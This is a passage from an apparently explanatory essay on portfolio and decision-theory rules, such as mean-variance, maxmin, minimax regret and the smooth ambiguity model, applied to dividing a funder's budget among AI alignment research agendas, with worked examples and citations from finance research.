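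The S-process applies the marginal-value rule to each evaluator's beliefs separately rather than to the group's combined beliefs. This works well if enthusiasts tend to know something the others don't. If they are more often wrong, it directs money to projects that someone has overrated, and the chance that someone overrates a given project grows with the number of evaluators.

The simulated "average evaluator" partly offsets this. In 2025, FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $676,000 from the average evaluator and $243,000 from the twelve real ones. In the same round, PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, got $1,002,000 from the freedom panel, $12,000 from the main panel and nothing from the average evaluator. These figures don't measure evaluators' opinions exactly, because an evaluator may leave out a project that someone else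 has already funded.

The curves can also show where additional money would go. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated budgets $5 million and $15 million larger. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would receive $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would receive $220,000 and then $990,000. The shares change as the budget grows because evaluators draw a separate curve for each applicant, whereas the formula with a single k gives each agenda the same share of any budget.

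## Mean-variance rules

Under the marginal-value rule, a funder makes the same split whether A and B tend to succeed together or have nothing to do with each other. Markowitz's mean-variance rule is the simplest one that takes correlation into account. The funder chooses the shares that maximise

expected payoff − (L/2) × variance,

where the shares add up to one and none is negative. L is a number that expresses how much the funder dislikes variance. To get the variance of a split, the funder squares each share, multiplies it by that agenda's variance, and adds up the results. For each pair of agendas, the funder then adds twice the product of their shares and their covariance.

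The formula's value for a split is that split's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff the funder would accept in place of the gamble. With L = 2, putting everything into A is worth 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 per dollar, so the funder would trade a 30 percent chance of 100 million units of benefit for a guaranteed 9 million. A lower L suits a funder who finds that trade too cautious.

The rule's main attraction is that it can favor an agenda for being different from the others. *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022) gives an example with three research projects that share a goal. Two use almost the same promising method, and reviewers expect returns of 1.00 and 0.95 from them. The third uses another method, and reviewers expect a return of only 0.70.

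An agency that can afford two projects and ranks proposals by score will fund the first two, for an average return of 0.975 with a standard deviation of 0.27. If it instead funds the projects with expected returns of 0.95 and 0.70, the average falls to 0.825 and the standard deviation to 0.17. The first pair has a correlation of 0.9, while the second pair is uncorrelated. A sufficiently risk-averse agency should therefore turn down the proposal its reviewers liked best. Franzoni and colleagues, whom Buzzacchi quotes, see a fairness problem, since an applicant can lose a grant to someone with a lower score.

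In *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier* (2012), Bisias, Lo and Watkins proposed using portfolio theory to allocate biomedical research funding at the US National Institutes of Health. They treated funding as an investment and changes in years of life lost to disease as the return. According to Bisias's summary, they estimated means, variances and covariances for categories of disease from data for 1980 to 2007. They then calculated the efficient frontier, the set of allocations with the highest expected return for each level of risk.

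People in AI safety have mostly made the argument without formulas. Krakovna thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work was quite useful despite being controversial, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Krakovna also raised the idea of filtering proposals for quality and then choosing by lottery among those that pass, to keep the range of approaches wide.

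### The example under the mean-variance rule

With L = 2, the funder gives about $53 million to A, $18 million to B and $30 million to C (these add up to 101 because of rounding). If A and B were independent, the split would be $52 million, $37 million and $11 million. The correlation hardly changes A's share but moves $19 million from B to C, because B now adds to a risk the funder is already taking with A.

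At the best split, the last dollar is worth the same in every agenda, as under the marginal-value rule, but here its value is measured after subtracting a penalty for risk. The penalty is L times the covariance between the agenda and the whole split. It is 0.253 for A, 0.153 for B and 0.053 for C. Subtracting these penalties from the chances of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 leaves 0.047 for each agenda.

The table shows how the split depends on L. The shares are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns are in millions of units of benefit. The bottom row shows the split with the lowest possible variance, which a funder approaches as L grows without limit.

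| L | A | B | C | Expected benefit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 43 |
| 2 | 53 | 18 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 22 | 48 | 18 | 24 |
| Lowest variance | 15 | 25 | 60 | 15 | 23 |

Moving from L = 0 to L = 2 reduces the expected benefit by about a quarter and the standard deviation by about a third. The trade-off gets worse after that. Going from L = 5 to the lowest possible variance reduces the expected benefit by another 3 million units and the standard deviation by only 1 million.

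The theory does not determine L, and plausible values lead to very different budgets. A gets everything when L is below about 0.84, and C gets more than A when L is above about 3. Two funders with identical beliefs about the research could therefore disagree about which agenda should get the most money. These values of L apply when the funder measures benefit per dollar of its budget, and they would have to change if it measured benefit in other units.

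### Why C looks safe

C gets more money as the funder becomes more averse to risk, even though it is the agenda most likely to fail. This is partly because C is independent of the other agendas and partly because the rule uses variance to measure risk. An agenda with probability *p* of working has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. C has the lowest variance of the three because it nearly always yields nothing. An agenda with a 90 percent chance of working would have the same variance.

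This can produce absurd results. Suppose the funder uses L = 5 and then learns that C's chance of working is only 0.05. C's share rises from 48 to 54 percent, because the drop in variance outweighs the drop in expected payoff. Or suppose there is a fourth agenda that is certain to fail. Its expected payoff and variance are both zero, and with L = 5 the formula would have the funder give it about $43 million. An investor using the same formula would put that money in a safe asset and still have it at the end of the year, but the funder would have spent it on work that achieves nothing.

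The second result appears only when L is above about 2.9, so a funder could avoid it by choosing a lower L. But a moderate L still penalises rare, large successes. Suppose an agenda has a 1 percent chance of working and would yield 30 units per dollar if it did. Its expected payoff is 0.30, the same as A's, so a funder who maximised expected value would be indifferent between them. But its variance is 8.91, about 42 times A's. If this agenda were added to the example and were independent of the others, a funder with L = 2 would give it about $1.4 million of the $100 million.

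Most of that variance comes from the possibility of doing far better than expected, which no funder wants to avoid. Buzzacchi argues that variance measures risk well when returns are spread evenly around their average, as returns on financial securities roughly are, but that research often either succeeds or fails, with failure much more likely. Buzzacchi says a funder who penalizes variance will always reject such projects unless they separately value a small chance of a huge gain.

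One remedy is to count only results below some level. If the funder counts shortfalls from an agenda's own expected payoff, the average squared shortfall is 0.063 for A and 0.089 for the 1 percent agenda, so most of the penalty disappears. C still looks safest, at 0.009, because an agenda with a low expected payoff cannot fall far below it. If the funder instead counts shortfalls from a fixed target of one unit per dollar, the figures are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C, and C becomes the riskiest of the three. That order seems more sensible for alignment, where the funder needs something to work and an expected failure is as bad as a surprising one. But it only ranks the agendas by their chance of failure, which the funder knew before measuring any variance.

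Returns to research may be even more uneven. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), whose findings Buzzacchi reviews, studied patents, start-ups, new drugs and other technological ventures. In every sample, the top 10 percent of ventures brought in more than 48 percent of the revenue, and often more than 80 percent. These figures may reflect a power law, in which the chance of a payoff larger than x is proportional to x^−α. If α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and if α is 1 or less, the expected payoff is infinite too.

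If α were 1.5, an agenda would have a finite expected payoff but infinite variance, so a funder with any L above zero would have to give it nothing, however high the expected payoff. Spreading money over many such projects does little to make the average result predictable, because one very large success can outweigh all the others. Scherer and Harhoff found that diversification works better if returns follow a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail but has finite variance.

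The benefits of alignment research presumably have a ceiling, because the problem can only be solved once, so their variance is probably finite. But any estimate of that variance would depend mostly on how large and how likely the biggest successes are, and nobody has observed one. Buzzacchi writes that when success is this rare, estimates of correlation are even less reliable than estimates of the chance of success, and that judging projects one at a time may be a good second best.

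### Errors in the estimates

Markowitz reportedly split his retirement savings equally instead of using his own method, explaining that he would feel stupid if the stock market rose without him or fell with all his money in it. Collins retells the story in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* to introduce a long argument among economists about whether equal shares do better than optimised ones in practice.

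In the best-known study, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared an equal split with 14 other models, including the basic mean-variance rule and many extensions meant to protect it from errors in the estimates. They used seven datasets of monthly returns, among them portfolios of American industries, national stock indexes, and American stocks grouped by company size and valuation.

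For each month, the 2006 draft *1/N* estimated the inputs from the previous ten years of returns, chose a portfolio for each model, and recorded what each portfolio earned the following month. It judged the results by certainty equivalent, how much trading each model required, and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation.

None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares on any of the three measures. In the dataset of S&P 500 sectors, equal shares achieved a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.19. The mean-variance rule would have achieved 0.38 for an investor who knew the true averages and covariances for the whole period, but it achieved only 0.08 for an investor who had to estimate them from ten years of past returns.

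Small errors in the inputs can cause large errors in the split. In an example from the draft, two assets both have an expected return of 8 percent, the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula puts 635 percent of the money into it, funded by selling borrowed units of the other. A funder can't make negative grants, but with the same estimates would give everything to the first asset.

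DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data an investor would need. If the investor knows the variances and covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, the mean-variance rule does better on average than equal shares once the number of months exceeds

N / (S² − E²),

where N is the number of assets, S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E is that of equal shares. For American shares they took S to be 0.15 and E to be 0.12. With 25 assets, the answer is 25/0.0081, or about 3,100 months. Having to estimate the covariances as well makes it somewhat longer. Their published figures are about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, which is 250 and 500 years.

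A funder with three agendas has fewer numbers to estimate. Putting N = 3 into the formula gives about 370 months, or 31 years. In the one dataset with three assets, the basic mean-variance rule achieved a higher certainty equivalent than equal shares, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Alignment agendas have no return history, and they produce evidence far more slowly than shares do. To estimate a chance of success of about 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05, a funder would need the outcomes of 64 comparable agendas. Estimating the correlation between A and B is harder, because the funder will see their joint outcome only once.

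In the example, if the best guesses are right, the optimised 53/18/30 split has a certainty equivalent of 13.5 million units at L = 2, compared with 12.9 million for equal shares. Optimising therefore gains the funder about 0.6 million. If the experts can't really tell the agendas apart and each has a 0.20 chance of working, with the correlations unchanged, the optimised split is worth only 12.2 million. Equal shares are still worth 12.9 million, so optimising loses the funder about 0.7 million.

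### Replies and repairs

Many economists have since claimed to beat equal shares. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), whose paper Collins summarises, blamed the inputs. In February 2009, the S&P 500 had returned an average of about −6 percent over the previous five years, and bonds about 3 percent. The test extrapolated from averages like these, though no sensible investor would have expected stocks to keep losing money. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer histories, or even simple made-up figures that seemed plausible, the optimised portfolios beat equal shares.

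This reply helps alignment funders because they have to use judgement, and Markowitz never meant investors to copy recent averages into his formula. Allen and colleagues (2019) found that investors need only modest forecasting ability to do better by optimising. It is unclear whether alignment experts have even that, since nobody has been able to check their forecasts of which agendas will work.

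Many of the claimed wins over equal shares also may not hold up. Hsu and colleagues (2018) argued that most of them disappear after correcting for data snooping, in which researchers try many methods and report the ones that happened to win. Li warns that the choice of datasets can distort a comparison that uses only a few. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original test with data up to 2023. More strategies than before beat equal shares on some datasets, but again none did so on every dataset and measure.

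Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, offer an explanation for why equal shares can perform well. If a single common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out, equal shares approach the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows. They also cite a proof by Pflug and colleagues that equal shares are nearly optimal when ambiguity is high. Yuan and Zhou beat equal shares by blending them with an optimised portfolio, but only when there were few assets relative to the amount of data. Alignment funders always have little data, even when they are choosing among few agendas.

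A funder who still wants to use the rule can limit how uneven the split gets, for example by setting a minimum share for each agenda. DeMiguel and colleagues tested a model that minimised variance while giving every asset at least half of an equal share, and it was among the best of the optimised models. In the example, this minimum would be about 17 percent. It would change the split at L = 1 from 90/10/0 to 67/17/17 and leave the splits at L = 2 and L = 5 unchanged.

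Minimising variance works fairly well for shares because it lets investors ignore expected returns, which are harder to estimate than covariances. It would be a mistake for alignment agendas. In the example, an agenda's variance depends entirely on its chance of working, so a funder can't know one without the other. The lowest-variance split also gives 60 percent of the money to the agenda most likely to fail.

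The other repair is shrinkage, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the average. In the tests on financial data, shrinkage helped little by itself but worked better with constraints. If the funder moves the three chances halfway to their average of 0.20, they become 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the split at L = 2 changes from 53/18/30 to 41/22/36.

A funder with no confidence in the ranking could set all three probabilities to 0.20. Every split then has the same expected payoff and the three variances are equal, so only the correlation matters, and the split is 29/29/43 for any L above zero. That is close to the 25/25/50 split from counting A and B as one agenda and dividing the money equally between that agenda and C. C now gets more because it is less correlated with A and B, and a low estimated chance of working no longer reduces its variance. The funder still needs a rough estimate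 of the correlation, but can get one by asking which assumptions the agendas share, without knowing which of them will work.

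## Robust rules: guarding against the worst case

A funder who sets all three chances to 0.20 admits that the best guesses may be wrong, but still acts on a single set of probabilities. Under a robust rule, the funder considers every set of probabilities they could defend and looks for a split that does acceptably well under all of them.

The standard robust rule is maxmin expected utility. For each way of splitting the money, the funder finds the lowest expected benefit under any defensible set of probabilities, then picks the split where this figure is highest.

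Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, motivated the rule with another of Ellsberg's experiments. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. As with the urn of 90 balls, no single probability can explain this. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that people with too little information to settle on one probability consider a whole set of them, and judge a bet by its lowest expected value. If the second urn could hold any mixture, a bet that pays $100 on either of its colours has a lowest expected value of zero, compared with $50 for the same bet on the first urn.

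Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. In standard theory, someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed with any third gamble. They require this only when the third option is a sure thing, because mixing in another gamble can provide a hedge. Someone who stakes $50 on each colour in the unknown urn is certain to win $50, although each bet alone has a lowest value of zero. They therefore add an axiom that a mixture of two equally good gambles is at least as good as either.

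This suits a funder who can't defend a probability of 0.30 for A against someone who thinks it is 0.10. But the axioms don't specify which probabilities to include, and in the example that choice determines the whole split.

### Which errors can happen together

Suppose first that each agenda's chance can lie anywhere in its range, whatever the others are. The worst case for any split is then that all three chances are at their lowest, which is 0.05 for A, 0.10 for B and zero for C. Giving all $100 million to B guarantees an expected 10 million units. Giving it all to A, or dividing it equally, guarantees only 5 million. The cautious funder therefore puts all the money into one agenda, as a funder who maximises expected value does, but chooses a different one.

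Now suppose the funder knows that exactly one of the three agendas will work but has no idea which. In the worst case, the agenda with the least money is the one that works. The funder can best guard against this by making the smallest share as large as possible, which means giving each agenda an equal share of $33 million.

A funder might also start from the best guesses but suspect that they are too high by some total amount, without knowing which agendas the error affects. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the agenda with the most money. If the chances could be too high by 0.2 in total, the worst-case value per dollar is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 for giving everything to A, 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 for splitting the money equally between A and B, and about 0.13 for equal shares across all the agendas.

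The best split changes in steps as the possible error grows:

| Possible total error | Best split (A/B/C) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100/0/0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 50/50/0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 33/33/33 |
| 0.6 or more | every split is worth zero at worst |

Spreading money guards against the worst case only when the agendas' chances of success can't all be at their lowest together. If they can, a second agenda offers no protection, and the funder may as well back the one with the highest minimum chance.

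### Minimax regret

Maxmin does not account for what the funder could have achieved with a different split. Giving everything to B, which looks safe, passes up 40 million expected units if A's chance turns out to be 0.50 and B's 0.10. This shortfall is called regret, and under the minimax-regret rule the funder chooses the split whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers this rule because a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best available one whatever the truth is.

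With only A and B to fund, the largest regret from a dollar in A is 0.25, when B's chance is 0.30 and A's is 0.05. The largest regret from a dollar in B is 0.40, when A's chance is 0.50 and B's is 0.10. The funder balances the two possible mistakes by making A's share times 0.25 equal to B's share times 0.40. That gives 62 percent to A and 38 percent to B, with a regret of at most 0.154 per dollar.

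Manski points out that a planner who minimises maximum regret splits the money between two options whenever either might be better, even with constant returns. His *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) allows an exception for large fixed costs, which would matter if an agenda such as C needed $40 million to start.

For three agendas, let a, b and c be the shares. The regret is largest when the best agenda's chance is at the top of its range and the others are at the bottom:

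- if A is best, 0.50 − (0.50a + 0.10b)
- if B is best, 0.30 − (0.05a + 0.30b)
- if C is best, 0.40 − (0.05a + 0.10b + 0.40c)

If one of these is larger than the others, the funder can reduce it by moving money to that agenda, so at the best split all three are equal. Each contains the worst-case payoff, 0.05a + 0.10b. Adding this back to all three leaves

0.50 − 0.45a = 0.30 − 0.20b = 0.40 − 0.40c.

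If t is the common value, then a = (0.50 − t)/0.45, b = (0.30 − t)/0.20 and c = (0.40 − t)/0.40. The shares add up to one when t is about 0.269, which makes them 51, 16 and 33 percent. Subtracting the worst-case payoff of 0.041 from t gives a maximum regret of 0.227 per dollar.

The table compares this split with the alternatives, in millions of units of benefit for the whole budget.

| Split (A/B/C) | Expected benefit at best guesses | Lowest expected benefit | Largest regret |
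|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 0/100/0 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 33/33/33 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| 51/16/33 | 22 | 4 | 23 |

The maxmin choice has the largest regret of the four, and the minimax-regret choice has the lowest worst case. C gets a third of the money despite its best guess of 0.10, because the top of its range is 0.40 and the calculation doesn't use the best guesses. If the top of C's range were 0.50, its share would rise to 43 percent.

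Manski also suggests recalculating the split whenever new evidence arrives, and notes that spreading money produces some of that evidence, since the planner sees how each option does. This works well for medical treatments, where results may arrive within months, but alignment agendas produce evidence much more slowly.

### Equal shares when ambiguity is high

*The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011) gives the best-known robust argument for equal shares. Its investor has a reference model, a best guess about the joint distribution of all the returns, and considers every distribution within some distance κ of it. The distance depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. These distributions form a ball of radius κ, and the investor chooses the portfolio with the lowest worst-case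 risk over that ball.

They showed that the worst-case risk of a portfolio is its risk under the reference model plus

C × κ × (a measure of how concentrated the shares are),

where C is a constant that depends on how the investor measures risk. Equal shares have the lowest possible concentration. When κ is small, the reference model matters most and the investor may concentrate. As κ grows, the second term outweighs the first, and the best portfolio approaches equal shares whatever the reference model was. In the simplest version, the measure of concentration is just the largest share. The earlier case of errors with a fixed total works in the same way, because the most a split can lose is the total error multiplied by its largest share. The funder in that case cares only about expected benefit, so the argument doesn't have to rely on aversion to risk.

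Equal shares can become optimal at a much smaller radius than the theorem guarantees. Pflug and colleagues tested the theorem on 151 weeks of returns from seven assets, including share indexes, gold and US Treasury bonds. For an investor who wanted to limit average losses in the worst weeks, equal shares became exactly optimal at a radius of 0.026, compared with the guaranteed 0.073.

The theorem requires constant returns and a convex risk measure, meaning that a mixture of two portfolios never has more risk than the average of their separate risks. The argument carries over to giving if funding one project doesn't change the results of another. A donor who is deeply and about equally unsure about several charities would then divide the money about equally among them. Diminishing returns would give the donor another reason to spread it.

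Being about equally unsure is a demanding condition. *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence* (Sass and Westphal, 2021) models an investor who can know more about some assets than others. As overall uncertainty grows, the investor's portfolio converges to equal shares only if the uncertainty is the same in every direction. If the errors are unrelated but differ in size, each asset's share becomes proportional to one divided by the square of its uncertainty. In the example, the ranges for A, B and C are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.40 wide, and using these widths gives a limiting split of 14/69/17. Most of the money goes to B, the agenda the funder knows most about.

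Sass and Westphal also found it striking that, in the limit, correlations between the assets' returns no longer affect the allocation. An equal split would give A and B two-thirds of the money between them, even though their outcomes are correlated.

The limit is also hard to apply to chances of success, because the theorem allows possible losses to grow forever and a chance can't fall below zero. If the errors in the chances add up to a fixed total, equal shares are best only while that total is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the funder instead measures error as a straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared errors), the split moves towards equal shares as the distance grows, but only as far as 50/33/17. At a distance of about 0.37, all three chances could be zero, and the rule no longer favours any split. Equal shares therefore require a lot of ambiguity, but not so much that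 every agenda might be worthless.

Pflug and colleagues treat the success of equal shares in empirical studies as a sign that the investors' models are inaccurate, and advise improving the models where possible. They don't recommend equal shares in general, which limits how far a funder can use the theorem to defend a fixed division.

### When only the links are unknown

The advice is the opposite for an investor who knows how each asset behaves on its own but not how the assets move together, a case Pflug and Pohl (2017) considered in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*. In the worst case, the assets all rise and fall together, so holding several offers no protection. For a large class of risk measures, an investor guarding against this case should put everything into the one asset with the best combination of return and risk.

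They compared doubt about the whole model with doubt about only the links between indexes, using daily returns from six national and regional share indexes in 2016. An investor who trusted the data completely would put more than half the money into the American S&P 500. That share fell towards one-sixth as doubt about the whole model increased, but it rose with doubt about the links alone, because the S&P 500 had performed best.

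In the example, links between the agendas affect the split under the mean-variance rule. If the links were as strong as the agendas' chances of success allow, B would work only if A does, and C only if B does. A funder with L = 2 who guarded against this would change the split from 53/18/30 to 75/0/25. C keeps some money because the proof doesn't cover variance as a risk measure. Pflug and Pohl likewise found that investors who use variance may still hold a mixture.

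Ambiguous probabilities are therefore not enough by themselves to justify diversifying. An alignment funder is probably closer to doubting the whole model than to doubting only how the agendas' chances of success are related, since nobody has good estimates of each agenda's own chance either. But this theory does not support equal shares for a funder who has some confidence in its ranking of agendas and worries mainly that they share hidden assumptions.

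### Is the worst case a sensible guide?

The most common complaint about maxmin is that the worst case is arbitrary. Even with every best guess unchanged, the whole $100 million would move from B to A if the bottom of A's range rose from 0.05 to 0.11, or if all the ranges were a little less than two-thirds as wide. Experts who struggle to estimate a chance of success will presumably find it even harder to say how low it could defensibly be.

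One reply is that the set doesn't have to include every probability someone can imagine. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the probabilities that a person's choices show they take seriously, and those might cover a fairly narrow range. This is reasonable, but it means the rule describes a funder's caution and gives no guidance on how cautious to be. Another option is to weigh all the candidate probabilities and subtract a penalty where they disagree, as ambiguity-averse rules do, so that one extreme estimate can't determine the decision by itself.

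Minimax regret depends less on the single worst case, but its result changes with the list of options. Suppose the funder adds a fourth agenda with the same range as C. The shares become 45 percent for A, 2 percent for B and 26 percent for each of the other two. A now gets about 20 times as much as B, up from about three times, even though the funder has learned nothing new about either. This is a drawback because surveys of the field could easily count one agenda as two.

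The rule may also fail to give a single answer once the funder has data to interpret. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a policy maker whose data, however plentiful, can't settle whether a new policy is better than the existing one. When this gap in knowledge is large enough, infinitely many ways of responding to the data achieve the lowest possible maximum regret, and some of them recommend noticeably different policies for the same results.

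Maxmin has a worse problem in that setting, because following it can mean doing nothing. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that under fairly general conditions a maxmin policy maker can do no better than keep the existing policy, even if the data strongly favour the new one. Similarly, if Sass and Westphal's investors have a safe asset and think every risky asset might return no more than it does, they can do no better than put all their money in the safe one. Sass and Westphal got their diversification results only by requiring investors to put a fixed amount into risky assets.

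Suppose the alignment funder could save its money, and each saved dollar was certain to yield 0.12 units later. Under maxmin with separate ranges, it would save all $100 million, because no agenda is guaranteed to yield more than 0.10 units per dollar. If every agenda might do harm, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, the funder would save even if saved money achieved nothing.

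Minimax regret largely avoids this problem because doing nothing can also lead to high regret. In the example, the funder would still spend everything, split 51/16/33, and would start saving only if a saved dollar were sure to yield more than about 0.166 units.

Saving isn't really a safe option for an alignment funder either, because the money might come too late or the best researchers might have moved to other work. If saving is about as ambiguous as the three agendas, it becomes a fourth option under the equal-shares argument and gets $25 million, leaving $75 million for the agendas.

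Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object more broadly to treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. They argue that people who choose this way will sometimes let sunk costs affect their decisions or avoid information, which most economists would call irrational. A funder that avoided information might, for example, decline a free evaluation of an agenda. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are ambiguous. Even if he is right, a funder that expects to learn more about its agendas should check that its rule doesn't lead it to turn down evidence.

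## Ambiguity-averse rules: a penalty where estimates disagree

People who would rather bet on red in Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls may give some weight to every possible mixture of black and yellow balls, not just the worst one, and still dislike not knowing where between 0 and 2/3 their chance of winning with black lies. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) turns this attitude into a decision rule.

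The decision maker works out the expected utility of an option under each candidate probability. They then apply a function, φ, to each result and average the answers, weighting each candidate by how plausible they find it. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, a result below the average lowers the score more than a result equally far above it raises the score. So for a given average, an option scores worse the more its expected utility varies between candidates.

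Suppose a bet pays $1, φ is the square root, and black's chance is equally likely to be 0 or 2/3. A bet on red scores √(1/3), or 0.58. A bet on black scores the average of 0 and √(2/3), which is 0.41. "Black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" scores 0.79. The rule therefore ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", as many people do, even though black's chance averages 1/3, the same as red's.

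Maxmin can explain the same choices, but it uses only the lowest expected payoff. In a 2003 draft, Klibanoff and colleagues compare two options under four equally plausible sets of probabilities. The first has expected payoffs of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and the second has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin rates both at 1.6. The smooth model ranks the first higher because its expected payoff depends less on which probabilities are right.

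The smooth model also separates what a funder believes from how much the funder dislikes ambiguity. Under maxmin, a wider set of probabilities could mean less knowledge or more caution, and you can't tell which from the set alone. An alignment funder is in much the same position as the manager in one of the draft's examples, who asks several experts about a venture's chance of success, gets several answers, and has some idea of how credible each expert is.

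### A formula for portfolios

Maccheroni and Marinacci (2013), in *Alpha as ambiguity*, adapted the smooth model to portfolios. Taboga (2004), in *A Simple Model of Robust Portfolio Selection*, had already given risk aversion and ambiguity aversion separate numbers. A funder using the 2013 criterion maximises

expected payoff − (L/2) × variance from risk − (T/2) × variance of the expected payoff across estimates.

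For A, these two variances are 0.1956 and 0.0144, which add up to the 0.21 used earlier. L measures the funder's dislike of risk, and T measures its dislike of ambiguity. If T equals L, the rule is the same as the mean-variance rule. An ambiguity-averse funder has a T greater than L.

Setting L to zero shows what the ambiguity penalty does by itself. Suppose the experts' errors are independent, so that someone who overrates A is no more likely to overrate B. The penalty on the next dollar given to an agenda is then T times its share times the variance of its estimates. With T = 10, A and B are equally attractive when

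0.30 − 0.144a = 0.20 − 0.025b,

where a and b are their shares. Since a + b = 1, A gets 74 percent. The last dollar is worth about 0.19 in either agenda, whereas the first dollar given to C would be worth only 0.10, so C gets nothing.

Shares are in millions of dollars, and the last two columns are in millions of units of benefit. The bottom row shows the split the funder approaches as T grows without limit.

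| T | A | B | C | Expected benefit | Standard deviation across estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| 10 | 74 | 26 | 0 | 27 | 9 |
| 50 | 27 | 73 | 0 | 23 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 72 | 8 | 21 | 4 |
| No limit | 12 | 70 | 18 | 19 | 4 |

B overtakes A when T is about 17, and C gets nothing until T passes about 54. B gets most of the money because experts agree about it, even though they agree it will probably fail.

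With other numbers too, the best guesses matter less as T grows, and each share approaches a value proportional to one divided by the variance of the estimates, as with Sass and Westphal's investors. Halving the standard deviation of an agenda's estimates quadruples its share relative to the others.

Correlated errors can concentrate the money further. If the experts' errors about A and B had a correlation of 0.5, the split at T = 50 would change from 27/73/0 to 14/81/5. A funder who also dislikes risk spreads the money more widely, because C's outcome is independent of the others. With L = 2, the split is 53/18/30 at T = 2, 41/29/29 at T = 10 and 25/50/25 at T = 50 (some totals differ from 100 because of rounding). B's share still grows as T rises, but C keeps at least a quarter of the money.

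The formula only approximates the smooth model and can give implausible results when T is high. At T = 50, giving everything to A scores 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06 per dollar, which ranks it below destroying the money, even though no expert thinks A does harm. The formula is exact when φ is exponential and the estimates are normally distributed, which allows for a few experts who are far more pessimistic than the rest.

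Suppose instead that half the experts put each agenda one standard deviation above its best guess and half put it one below. A's chance is then 0.18 or 0.42, and B's is 0.15 or 0.25. With an exponential φ and T = 50, the split is 83/17/0. A very ambiguity-averse funder gives most weight to the lowest estimates, and A's lower estimate is still higher than B's. So the shift towards B depends on how low the lowest estimates go. In the original example, some defensible estimates for A are as low as 0.05, half of B's minimum, which favours B.

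### Staying with what is familiar

Uppal and Wang (2003) found in *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification* that when an investor is very unsure how all returns behave together, even small differences in ambiguity between assets lead to a significantly under-diversified portfolio.

Markowitz recommended spreading money across many shares, while the economist and investor John Maynard Keynes recommended putting large sums into a few companies "which one thinks one knows something about". The model in *Keynes Meets Markowitz* (Boyle, Garlappi and colleagues, 2010) contains both recommendations as special cases.

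All the assets in the model are alike except in how ambiguous they are. The investor puts a confidence interval around each estimated return, with a narrower interval for a familiar asset, and assumes the return is at the bottom of the interval. This is a maxmin rule rather than the smooth model, but the money moves in the same direction. Equal intervals lead to equal holdings. With unequal intervals, the result depends on r, the estimated return divided by its standard error. If the intervals extend f standard errors for the familiar asset and u for the others, and the assets have a correlation of ρ, the investor holds

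- both kinds of asset if r is above f + (u − f)/(1 − ρ)
- only the familiar asset if r is between f and that figure
- neither if r is below f.

Suppose f is 0.75 and u is 1. The investor will hold unfamiliar assets only if r is above 1 when the assets are uncorrelated, above 1.25 when their correlation is 0.5, and above 3.25 when it is 0.9. Boyle and colleagues call this a "flight to familiarity". As assets become more correlated, the unfamiliar ones offer less diversification to make up for their ambiguity.

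They then fitted the model to the American stock market. An investor with intervals of 1 standard error for the market and 0.75 for one familiar stock would put 20 percent into that stock and 80 percent into the market. If the market's interval widened to 1.5, the investor would hold only the familiar stock, and with intervals of 2 for everything, the investor would hold no stocks. Fairly modest differences in familiarity can therefore produce lopsided portfolios.

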